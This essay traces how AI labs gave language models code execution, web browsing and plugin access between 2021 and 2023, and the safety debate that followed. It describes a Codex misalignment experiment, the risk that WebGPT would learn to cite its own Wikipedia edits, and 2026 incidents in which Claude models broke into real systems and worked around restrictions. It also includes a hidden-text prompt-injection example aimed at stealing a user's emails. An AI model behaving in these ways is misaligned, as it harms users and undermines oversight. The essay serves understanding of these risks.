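# How AI labs gave language models code and web access, 2021–2023, and the safety reaction

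## What access means, and how OpenAI taught a model to write code

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. A user gets an answer by supplying the beginning of a text. Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the GPT models, extended what such models could do, and other companies and independent programmers followed. They trained models to write computer programs, let them look things up on the live web, ran the programs they wrote, and connected them to outside services. Some researchers concerned with the long-run safety of AI objected that the companies were giving up a precaution, and the builders and their defenders answered them.

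People use the word "access" loosely in this dispute. A language model by itself can only output text. If it outputs a command to delete a file, nothing happens to the file unless someone has written software to carry out the command. In this arrangement, known as tool use, the software checks the output for commands in an agreed format, carries them out and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. What a model can affect therefore depends on that software and its permissions, and can differ greatly between two copies of the same model.

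Four degrees of access matter here. In the most limited, the model writes code and a programmer decides whether to run it. In the second, the code runs automatically in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, as in OpenAI's Code Interpreter in 2023. In the third, the model reads the web. Software fetches the pages named in the model's output and returns their text, including anything strangers have written there. In the fourth, the model acts on outside services, for example by sending an email or placing an order. The ordering is rough, because code in a sandbox that fails to contain it may do all of these things, and on some websites simply requesting a page can change something.

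The timing of access also matters. During training, the result of running a program or opening a page can change the model's parameters, and so affect its behaviour in all later uses. During use, the parameters normally stay fixed and the result only enters the text the model is processing, but the public is now using the system. A developer can grant access at one stage without granting it at the other.

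### Boxing and self-improvement

Boxing means keeping an AI system safe by limiting its contact with the outside world. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a 2002 mailing-list post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky listed two role-plays in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. He had offered ten dollars to a gatekeeper who could keep him confined through at least two hours of typed conversation. Both volunteers let him out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so the episodes are limited evidence about real AI systems, but they suggested that the human gatekeeper was the weak point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described boxing as one way to limit what an AI can do, and thought such limits would help only temporarily at best.

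Recursive self-improvement is the older idea. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed could then design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts how quickly this could happen. Yudkowsky thought a single system might get far ahead of everyone quickly, while Hanson expected slower progress spread over many contributors. Much of the work of building AI is writing programs, so a model that can program is directly relevant to the argument. Both worries underlie the rules that the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023 accused AI companies of breaking.

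### Codex and its test

OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-3, their general-purpose model of 2020, could write simple programs although nobody had trained it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when they deliberately trained models for this. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This gave them 179 GB of distinct files, or 159 GB after they removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines. They then trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters further on these files, for 100 billion tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). Starting from a model that already handled English made training converge faster but, to their surprise, did not improve the result. The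 objective was still to predict the next token, so training did not reward the models for writing programs that worked.

The team had to run the programs to find out whether they worked. Earlier studies had mostly compared the text of generated code with a reference solution, but similarity in text doesn't reliably show whether two programs do the same thing. Chen and colleagues wrote a test called HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Each has the name and inputs of a function, a short description in English, and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are small checks that run the function on known inputs and compare the answers. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. The problems varied widely in difficulty. A sample from the largest Codex model had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, but a 0.5% chance of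 correctly writing the decoder for a simple cipher.

The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters whose training text included some GitHub code, solved about 11%. A Codex with 300 million parameters, a twentieth the size of GPT-J, did slightly better than GPT-J, so the choice of training data accounted for much of the gain.

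Allowing more attempts changed the picture. The measure that the team used, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. For each problem they drew n samples from the model, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Suppose that 3 of 10 samples pass. For k = 5 there are C(7, 5) = 21 all-failure groups among C(10, 5) = 252 groups, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 1 it is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. One might be tempted to take the 0.30 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is consistently too low. They used 200 samples per problem and averaged over the problems.

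Codex solved roughly 70% of HumanEval problems within 100 attempts. Codex-S, a version the team trained further on correct stand-alone functions, solved 37.7% at the first attempt and 77.5% within 100. The 100-attempt scores overstate how useful the models would be as everyday assistants, because somebody has to pick out the working program, and a programmer in the middle of a task seldom has a full set of tests ready. When the team instead picked the sample to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%.

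Codex also had clear weaknesses. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student finishing an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex. When they chained simple text operations together ("convert to lowercase", then "remove every third character"), its pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added step. Human programmers don't fail this way. These scores are now out of date. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two models had helped its engineers, even before release, complete software migrations (moves of existing programs to a new language or system) that would otherwise have been infeasible.

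### The sandbox and the hazard analysis

Running thousands of programs that no one has read is a security risk even if the model that wrote them is harmless. Generated programs are often wrong, and some of the public code on GitHub is malicious. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox to stop programs from altering the host machine, remaining on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. They designed it to contain buggy and malicious code, not a scheming AI. They used gVisor, a tool that gives each program an imitation of the machine's resources, and added firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

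The team also ran model-written code while preparing training material, well before OpenAI released anything to customers. For Codex-S, they gathered about 50,000 practice problems from programming contests and open-source projects and had the largest Codex model attempt each one 100 times. They threw out every problem that no attempt solved, because it was probably ambiguous or too hard.

The paper includes a long analysis of hazards, and safety researchers particularly noticed its treatment of misalignment. Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it gives the user something unwanted even though it can produce what the user wants and can tell which of the two is wanted. To test for this, they wrote solutions to 30 HumanEval problems with subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far. They placed three worked examples before a new task, either all correct or all faulty. Codex wrote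 worse code after faulty examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little.

One might expect a next-token predictor to behave this way, since buggy code on GitHub tends to come with more buggy code. The researchers considered another explanation, that unusual input had merely confused the model, but thought it unlikely to matter much because GitHub is full of poor code. Their argument is weaker in claiming that the model could tell the two situations apart. They inferred this from the assumption that the model could easily be trained to recognise the instruction to write correct code, but they did not do the training. They expected little harm from such behaviour in current models but thought the problem "likely to become worse, not better" as models became more capable. They warned that a much stronger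 model that had learned to win users' approval might write code that looks good on careful inspection but does something harmful.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex was poor at writing stand-alone malicious programs, although it readily wrote code to encrypt all the files in a directory, a component of ransomware. It was no better at finding vulnerabilities than rudimentary scanning tools. The team concluded that it did not materially lower the barrier to making malware. The more immediate problem was security flaws in ordinary code. When asked to set up encryption, Codex models frequently used settings that experts agree nobody should use, such as keys that are too short, and larger models were not clearly better. The team advised that qualified people review the code before running it, and worried that people would stop checking as the models improved.

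The Codex paper does not discuss recursive self-improvement. The nearest passage, in an appendix on security, says that Codex could speed up some machine-learning development and was "somewhat effective" at producing routine machine-learning code. The paper treats this as a question of later misuse. It also describes using a model's own attempts at problems to help select the training problems for Codex-S, but presents this as quality control. One model was helping to make the next, though its contribution was very small and under human direction.

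### Who ran the code

Codex reached the public through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests lines or whole functions as a programmer types. GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of Copilot, with a limited number of places, on 29 June 2021. It ran on a production version of Codex. Howard (2021), in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?*, explains that each suggestion appears in grey and that pressing Tab inserts it. The programmer then decides whether to run the finished program. This is the most limited degree of access, though accepting a suggestion is much quicker than reading it.

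On 10 August 2021 OpenAI (2021) opened an improved Codex to selected developers through its API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive its continuation. OpenAI contrasted Codex with GPT-3, which could affect the world only "through the mind of the reader". Codex produced working code, so people could now give commands in English to any software with an API. OpenAI wrote that Codex could "execute them on the user's behalf", though the model still returned only text, and a developer's application ran it. An application could run the code without showing it to the user, in which case the developer who had set it up made the decision to run it. As a safeguard, OpenAI said it would review applications and scale them up gradually. By May 2022, OpenAI (2022) counted 70 applications that used Codex.

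Few safety researchers wrote about any of this in 2021. The clearest response was Rohin Shah's, in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, praised the misalignment experiment. He thought it captured the fear that dangerous systems would "know" how to do what we want but not be "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that a program built to find the likeliest continuation does what its makers intended when it follows bugs with bugs, and that talk of motivation suggests goals for which there was little evidence. Shah replied that he had ascribed no goals to Codex, and that what matters is whether the system solves the user's problem, whatever its training objective. They disagreed about how to describe the model, not about the sandbox or the API.

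People took a little longer to connect Copilot to self-improvement. In 2022 the forum post *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* suggested that AI that helps people build AI might look like Copilot, though probably only after further iterations. It also predicted a release that year that most engineers would want to use.

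## WebGPT and the first argument over web access

WebGPT, a research prototype that OpenAI described in December 2021, issued commands that OpenAI's own software carried out on the live web, during training as well as in use. With Codex, by contrast, a programmer or an outside developer's application decided what code to run.

GPT-3 often made up facts, and checking them took people a long time. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues taught the model to look things up and quote its sources, so that a person could judge an answer against its references. They thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project. Both worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and much of the motivation came from people in that field. Hilton, who led the project, later described it as a way to explore truthfulness and the supervision of AI systems whose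 work people can't easily check. The argument that followed was therefore largely among people who shared a concern about dangerous AI.

### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could process only text, so the team built a text-based browser. At each step, the model receives the question, the passages quoted so far, a list of past actions, the title and visible text of the current page, and the number of actions left. It must then output one command. It can search Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, return to the top or go back. It can also stop, either to write an answer or because the question is nonsensical or too controversial. The software ignores any other output but still counts it toward the action limit.

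The paper illustrates this with a question about how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. By the point shown, the model has used four commands to search Bing for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", open an article called "Gifts From Crows", quote its claim that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans, and return to the search results. It now receives a page with two numbered results, an article about making friends with crows (0) and the article it quoted (1), along with a note that 96 actions remain. Its next command could open link 0, try another search or end the browsing.

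After every command, the software replaces the old text with a new description, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps. Four steps into the crow question, only one quoted sentence and an entry in the list of actions remain from the article.

The quote command works only if the passage appears on the current page, ignoring capitals and spacing, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it can still choose a bad source or misread a good one. Browsing ends when the model outputs a stop command, runs out of actions or reaches the length limit for its references. If it has collected at least one reference, it then receives the question again with the numbered quotations and writes its answer from them.

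The team also controlled what the model could read. The software reduced pages to plain text and removed links to Reddit and Quora, where the model might have found answers to copy. It blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### Training and results

Ordinary training on text doesn't teach a model these commands. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' commands. Imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond the contractors, so the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two answers to the same question, along with their references, and chose the better one. Answering a question took about 15 minutes and comparing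 two answers took about 10, or about 5,000 hours in total. Five of the 56 contractors supplied around half of the data.

From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

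The team used these scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model browsed and answered, and the team adjusted its parameters to raise the score, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation model. In best-of-64 sampling, the parameters stayed fixed, and the model produced 64 answers to a question, from which the team took the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the plain imitation model 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the team's best system, with 175 billion parameters, used imitation and best-of-64 sampling without reinforcement learning.

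People preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the citations and hired new judges. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with the contractors, partly because people on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which the judges weren't told to reward.

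The system did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. These scores were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

The researchers also saw a flaw in the training. The judges did no research of their own, so the model earned high scores for references they found convincing, whether or not those references fairly represented the evidence. The model showed early signs of picking sources to suit the assumptions in a question.

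### What the builders wrote about the risk

That incentive is behind the main example in the paper's short section on live web access. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking source. If the model discovered this trick during reinforcement learning, training would probably reinforce it, even if no contractor had demonstrated it, because the resulting answer would score well.

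WebGPT could send queries to Bing and follow existing links but could not fill in forms, so the team judged the risk from side effects to be "very low". They added that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to gain more access, citing the science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*. They thought WebGPT fell far short of that level.

In its public announcement, OpenAI was a little more candid, acknowledging that following existing links can have side effects. On some websites, opening a link can log a user out or delete a file. Based on its experience with GPT-3, OpenAI thought the model was nowhere near able to exploit this dangerously.

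Nakano and colleagues proposed that as capabilities increase, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for giving models access to the web, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which plant opportunities to misbehave and alert the developers if a model takes one. The paper describes no such test of WebGPT, so its low estimate of risk rested on reasoning about the commands and on the model's evident weakness. Both were good reasons in 2021. The proposal did not specify who would judge the proof or how much would be enough.

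### Facebook's earlier model

In July 2021, before OpenAI's WebGPT, *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) presented a chatbot from Facebook AI Research that used a search engine. One model read the conversation and wrote a search query. The search engine returned five documents, and a second model used their text to write a reply. The system could not follow links or choose a next step after seeing the results.

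It also had less contact with the live web. In the main experiments, Bing supplied only a list of addresses, and the software looked up those pages in a stored copy of the web from November 2020. The researchers used live Bing search when people tested the chatbot in conversation. The testers marked 46.5% of its replies as knowledgeable and 5.3% as factually incorrect, compared with 38.6% and 7.1% for a version without search. In their section on societal impact, Komeili and colleagues discussed toxic and false web pages but not side effects. They called internet access "a natural step" towards systems that interact with the world, and suggested goal-directed tasks as future work.

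The WebGPT paper doesn't cite Facebook's chatbot work. A commenter in the later dispute cited that work as some evidence that OpenAI had followed the field and so had not sped it up, but added that the two kinds of access were hardly comparable. That seems right, because Facebook's chatbot turned a conversation into one search query, while WebGPT chose up to a hundred actions in a row, each depending on the last.

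### Habryka, Hilton and Christiano

When OpenAI announced WebGPT, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked whether the company had just let GPT-3 out of the box. One commenter concluded that organisations able to build advanced AI don't practise boxing, which means isolating an AI from the outside world. A fuller argument followed on the forum in 2022.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the direction of research WebGPT represented, though he did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous. He described WebGPT as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet" and wrote that he could think of hardly any worse path for AI research in terms of immediate risk. He expected its main effect to be that more people would do similar work, and mentioned the start-up Adept as a possible example. He was worried less about a model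 escaping from a box than about training one in a setting that strongly rewards it for pursuing goals, where its actions have permanent effects and people struggle to supervise them.

His description fits WebGPT only in part. The team trained some versions by reinforcement learning on the live web, but its best system used best-of-64 sampling instead. This method can select an answer that relied on a trick, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't make the model more likely to use the trick again. This weakens the criticism of the system OpenAI favoured, but not of the direction of the research.

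Hilton had considered this objection in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* before Habryka made it. He thought it was worth taking seriously but weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would bring a meaningful benefit, and these would greatly hinder research. He favoured careful evaluation and monitoring instead, arguing that working with models that have some access would expose risks "while the stakes are still low" and teach institutions to handle them. But he singled out training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world as a line researchers should consider carefully before crossing.

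Habryka was baffled by the argument that restrictions would inconvenience researchers. He thought that if even slight access would let capable models do great harm, access should be severely restricted despite the inconvenience. He expected OpenAI to lead by taking the obvious safety precautions, and thought that giving them up because they were burdensome was the kind of attitude that could end in human extinction. He also disputed that only severe restrictions help, since partial ones would still make it harder for a model to build up a picture of the outside world or learn how to manipulate people. He largely agreed with Hilton about discovering risks early, but he wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop, which he thought the WebGPT work had not conveyed. The paper's rule about the burden of proof partly addressed this concern but set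 no stopping point.

Christiano, who had discussed these risks with the WebGPT team early on, defended the project on different grounds. He thought that most of the danger came from how intelligent a model was, especially from models that deceived their developers or pursued their objectives in ways people didn't understand. In his view, withholding the web made a model only a little safer but much less useful, and a developer would do better to take a slightly less intelligent model and let it do more. He doubted that many models would be dangerous with a browser but safe without one. He thought relying on that difference for safety would be very unstable, because a single leak from the laboratory could be catastrophic. He said developers should build an AI that wouldn't stab them when their backs were turned, and shouldn't build it if they couldn't do that.

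He accepted that several layers of protection are better than one, but considered withholding web access a minor layer, given the other powers an AI needs to be useful. He also expected that if a successor to WebGPT learned to get high scores by cheating, people would learn from the example with almost no direct harm. He made one substantial concession, which was that WebGPT was an impressive use of AI and publishing it might attract more people and money to the field. He could imagine this outweighing the benefits, but didn't believe it did.

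Habryka replied that Christiano was describing his own research, not the companies' plans. He believed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would in practice rely on imperfectly aligned models and prevent harm by limiting what the models could reach. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's statement, in a post on using AI for alignment research, that such systems would not need unrestricted internet access. Another commenter thought this misread the companies, whose researchers expected their training methods to produce aligned models. On this view, keeping a model offline during training is one way to align it, and the developer can add web access afterwards.

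Habryka and Christiano disagreed about what a norm against web access would do, and neither had any incidents to cite. Habryka thought it would slow a dangerous line of work and protect people while models were capable but still containable. Christiano thought it would mainly allow companies to build more intelligent models before anyone regarded them as dangerous.

### Limits return in 2026

By then OpenAI had offered browsing to the public since 2023, starting with a ChatGPT plugin, and models had become far more capable. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had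 discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported further unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

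OpenAI also had an incident, an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's timeline began with a training run of an experimental model and mentioned a reward signal, which he suspected explained what went wrong. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited internet access. In October the company announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson 2026) reports that they now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms the policy and describes a central system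 that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

After these incidents, Habryka's worry about training looks considerably more plausible. So does his claim that ordinary restrictions are worth having, since two leading companies adopted them for models much more capable than GPT-3. The drawbacks were evidently tolerable, as Facebook's work had suggested in 2021, when its researchers ran most of their experiments on stored pages. His prediction that WebGPT would lead others to follow is harder to judge, because companies had strong commercial reasons to connect their models to the web and the incidents don't show how much one research prototype contributed.

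Hilton was right that institutions can learn from low-stakes failures, since these failures changed company policy within months. But the lessons came almost five years after WebGPT, from much stronger models, and the WebGPT team had reported nothing similar. His proposed line would not have covered Anthropic's four cases, because the models affected the real world in tests that did not require it.

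The same cases are close to what Christiano meant by instability, because the barrier failed through an ordinary human mistake and the outcome then depended on how the models behaved. OpenAI's September pause also supports this view. But he seems to have underestimated how useful a barrier is, since a working one would have prevented the four break-ins. OpenAI now draws on both men's views by keeping models offline in training, as Habryka wanted, and by testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once its staff begin to use them.

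The rule about the burden of proof has also returned. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for the practice.

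## Toolformer, ChatGPT plugins and the first open-source agents

WebGPT learned to browse largely by imitating people, which took thousands of hours of paid work. In February 2023, researchers at Meta presented Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools from examples it had mostly produced itself. In March, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web, a code sandbox and other companies' services. About a week later, independent programmers were running GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, in loops where it chose its own next steps.

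### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built Toolformer, a research model, from GPT-J, the freely available model that OpenAI had compared with Codex. They gave it a calculator, a calendar that returned the date, a translation system, a question-answering system and a search engine. The search engine covered only a stored copy of Wikipedia, so Toolformer had no access to the live web.

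For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a few examples of how to call it. GPT-J then inserted candidate calls into ordinary web text wherever it assigned a high enough probability to starting one. Software ran all the calls. Many of the results were useless, and the researchers wanted to filter these out without paying people to read them.

They used the model's own prediction error. For the tokens that follow a call, the error is

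L = −(w₀ log p₀ + w₁ log p₁ + …)

where p₀ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, p₁ the probability it gives to the one after, and so on. The weights w fall from a third on the first token to zero after the fifth, so a result has to help almost immediately. L⁺ is the error when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the error with no call at all or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The researchers kept a call only if

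L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a margin that they set for each tool. Including the call without its result in the comparison ensures that the answer is what helps, and not just the question.

One text compared two temperatures for Venus, 735 K and 499 K, and gave the first as 1.47 times the second. Just before that figure, the model inserted a call dividing 735 by 499. The calculator returned 1.47, which lowered the prediction error by 1.59. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", the model tried dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, didn't help it predict the next figure, 65%, and the error rose by 0.02. Calls had to lower the error by at least 0.5 to be kept, so only the first qualified. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

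The filter measures whether a result makes the text more predictable, so irrelevant results can pass. The phrase "Catch this fast train to success" prompted a Wikipedia search that returned a passage about a 1971 pop single, which still lowered the error by 0.92. Schick and colleagues thought a little of this noise might be useful because it would teach the model not to follow every result blindly.

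Toolformer then trained GPT-J further on the text with the surviving calls left in. In use, the model writes a call, followed by a marker where the result should go. The software then pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on three sets of arithmetic word problems, scoring 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% against 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. With its tools switched off, Toolformer scored about the same as GPT-3 on the first set and worse on the other two, so the calculator accounted for most of the lead. Toolformer also did better at completing factual statements, but worse at general question answering, where it relied on Wikipedia search (48.8% against 65.9% on TriviaQA). Schick and colleagues blamed the simple search engine and Toolformer's inability to rephrase a query or look through several results.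 Toolformer also couldn't feed one tool's output into another, and they allowed it only one tool call per input in these tests.

Toolformer therefore could not run its own programs, read the live web or act on outside services. Tool results influenced its training, but the tools could not change anything in the world, and the training objective was still to predict text. Habryka's description of WebGPT as approximately reinforcement learning on the internet would not fit Toolformer. The paper's limitations section discusses the computation needed for tool calls and the difficulty of chaining tools together, but not safety.

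In the same month, Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list try Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model and answered questions using current search results. This was more than a month before OpenAI released its own browsing feature. Fortune (2023) later mentioned Bing Chat as one of the ways people had already been getting around ChatGPT's September 2021 knowledge cutoff.

### How a plugin worked

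OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023), defined plugins as tools designed for language models. OpenAI hosted two itself, a web browser and Code Interpreter. Other companies built the rest, and the first twelve included Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier.

To build a plugin, an outside developer needed an API, a specification listing the requests it accepted, and a manifest. The manifest was a short file with the plugin's name, the address of the specification, the login method, contact details and two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model. OpenAI's example plugin was a to-do list manager.

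Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation, and ChatGPT's software added a compact description of each to the prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by a developer in the forum post *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, users could not see this text. Suppose someone with the to-do plugin types "remind me to buy milk". Using the description in its prompt, the model outputs a request to add the item. The software sends the request to the developer's server, which returns a confirmation as text, and the model uses that to write its reply. WebGPT and Toolformer used tools in a similar way, but ChatGPT's model did not need training on each tool, so a developer could add a new one by describing it in English.

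### Three kinds of access

The browsing plugin could read the live web. Like WebGPT, it used a text-based browser and Bing search. Jacob Hilton, who had led WebGPT, was among the contributors OpenAI listed. OpenAI restricted the plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, so it couldn't submit forms or make most purchases, bookings and posts. The browser ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems, obeyed websites' rules against automated visitors, and showed users which sites it had visited. OpenAI wrote that the limit to GET requests reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Opening a link could still have side effects, as with WebGPT, and the address in a request can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

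Code Interpreter ran the Python programs that the model wrote. Users could upload files, and the session lasted for the whole conversation, so later programs could build on earlier ones. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) includes an example that uses a spreadsheet of sales at a fast-food chain. When asked for total food sales, excluding drinks, GPT-4 wrote a few lines to load the file, then a few more to add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda. It got the right answer, $89,706.

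In 2021 OpenAI's researchers had used a sandbox to test Codex on problems they had chosen, but now the model's programs ran automatically in response to requests from the public. OpenAI mainly wanted to prevent the code from having unintended effects on the outside world, so it put the interpreter behind a firewall, cut off its internet access and limited the resources of each session. It acknowledged that the lack of internet access made the tool less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff".

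Third-party plugins could take actions such as ordering groceries or sending a message, depending on what the developer offered. WebGPT's builders had avoided such effects, but they were the purpose of these plugins. OpenAI described the actions as "safe, constrained" and said they would follow a user's explicit request. Its documentation required developers to add a user confirmation step for POST requests, which send data to a server. This left outside companies to build an important safeguard for the riskiest kind of access.

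ChatGPT also kept some of these capabilities separate. As late as November 2023, Mialon and colleagues found that users had to choose between the code sandbox and a set of at most three third-party plugins. A program in the sandbox couldn't pass its results directly to a plugin that took real-world actions, although a user could copy them across by hand.

### Prompt injection and the staged release

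Before the launch, OpenAI employees and outside collaborators red-teamed the system, attacking it to find weaknesses. They found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions, misuse information users sent to them, and carry out "sophisticated prompt injection". The announcement gives no details of these tests and no success rate for the attacks. OpenAI said it had used the findings to restrict risky behaviour, make it clearer to users when a plugin was operating, and justify a gradual release.

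Prompt injection means hiding text in a page or file so that a model mistakes it for instructions. It is possible because the model receives the user's request, the plugin descriptions and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text. A page might include white text on a white background telling the model to look up the user's latest emails and send them somewhere. A model with an email plugin may do so, while one that can only summarise the page will at worst write a bad summary. Limiting the browser to GET requests doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads the hidden text and may act on it with its other tools. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated prompt injection through ChatGPT plugins, and Analytics India Magazine reported that such attacks could expose users' chat histories and personal information.

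OpenAI called its approach iterative deployment, releasing a system in stages to learn from its real use. The first users and developers came from a waiting list. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began offering browsing and third-party plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 12 May 2023, seven weeks after the announcement, and Code Interpreter on 6 July. Code Interpreter, which had no internet access, thus took twice as long to reach all subscribers as the plugins, which could act on outside services.

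On 3 July OpenAI switched browsing off. Users had found that ChatGPT might supply the full text of a web page if they asked for it by address. In a post that Digital Trends reproduced, OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners". Browsing returned for Plus subscribers on 27 September. The problem concerned publishers' rights and had little to do with the dangers that safety researchers had in mind, but it is a fair example of how iterative deployment was supposed to work. OpenAI learned of a fault once the product was in use and could withdraw the browser from everyone at once because it ran on the company's own servers.

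OpenAI phased out third-party plugins in spring 2024. Users could start no new plugin conversations from 19 March and could continue old ones only until 9 April, according to a notice on its forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. KnowTechie quotes OpenAI as explaining that people had taken up GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT it had introduced in November 2023. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had earlier said that plugins lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo. Willison wrote that he used browsing and Code Interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. None of them cited safety as the reason, and GPTs could still call outside services.

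### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

ChatGPT with plugins still needed a user to prompt each reply. An agent is a model run in a loop, so that it chooses each step towards a goal without further prompting from a person. WebGPT had worked this way when answering a single question. At the end of March 2023, two programs applied the idea to any goal a user typed in.

On 28 March, Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist, shared the first version of what became BabyAGI. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima had wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a start-up by itself. A friend came up with the name, and Nakajima said he did not mean to imply that the program was artificial general intelligence. The simplified version he published had 105 lines of code.

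The user gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task. The program sends the first task on its list to OpenAI's model, along with the objective and any relevant earlier results. It saves the answer in Pinecone, a database that can search text by meaning and serves as the program's memory. It then prompts the model to create new tasks based on the answer, and prompts it again to put the list in order. The program repeats these steps until someone stops it.

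Suppose the objective is to find a cheap venue for a conference, and the first task is to list what the venue must have. The model writes the list and then adds a task such as "compare the prices of three venues". When that task reaches the top, the model writes a comparison without looking anything up. Kahn reports that Nakajima's original program did not carry out its answers. At release, BabyAGI could neither browse nor run code, and it connected only to OpenAI and the database. Other developers, including the team behind LangChain, a toolkit for linking prompts together, soon made versions that could act on the internet. GPT-4 wrote an article about Nakajima's system from the code, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it as *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. The article listed a "security/safety agent" among possible future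 improvements.

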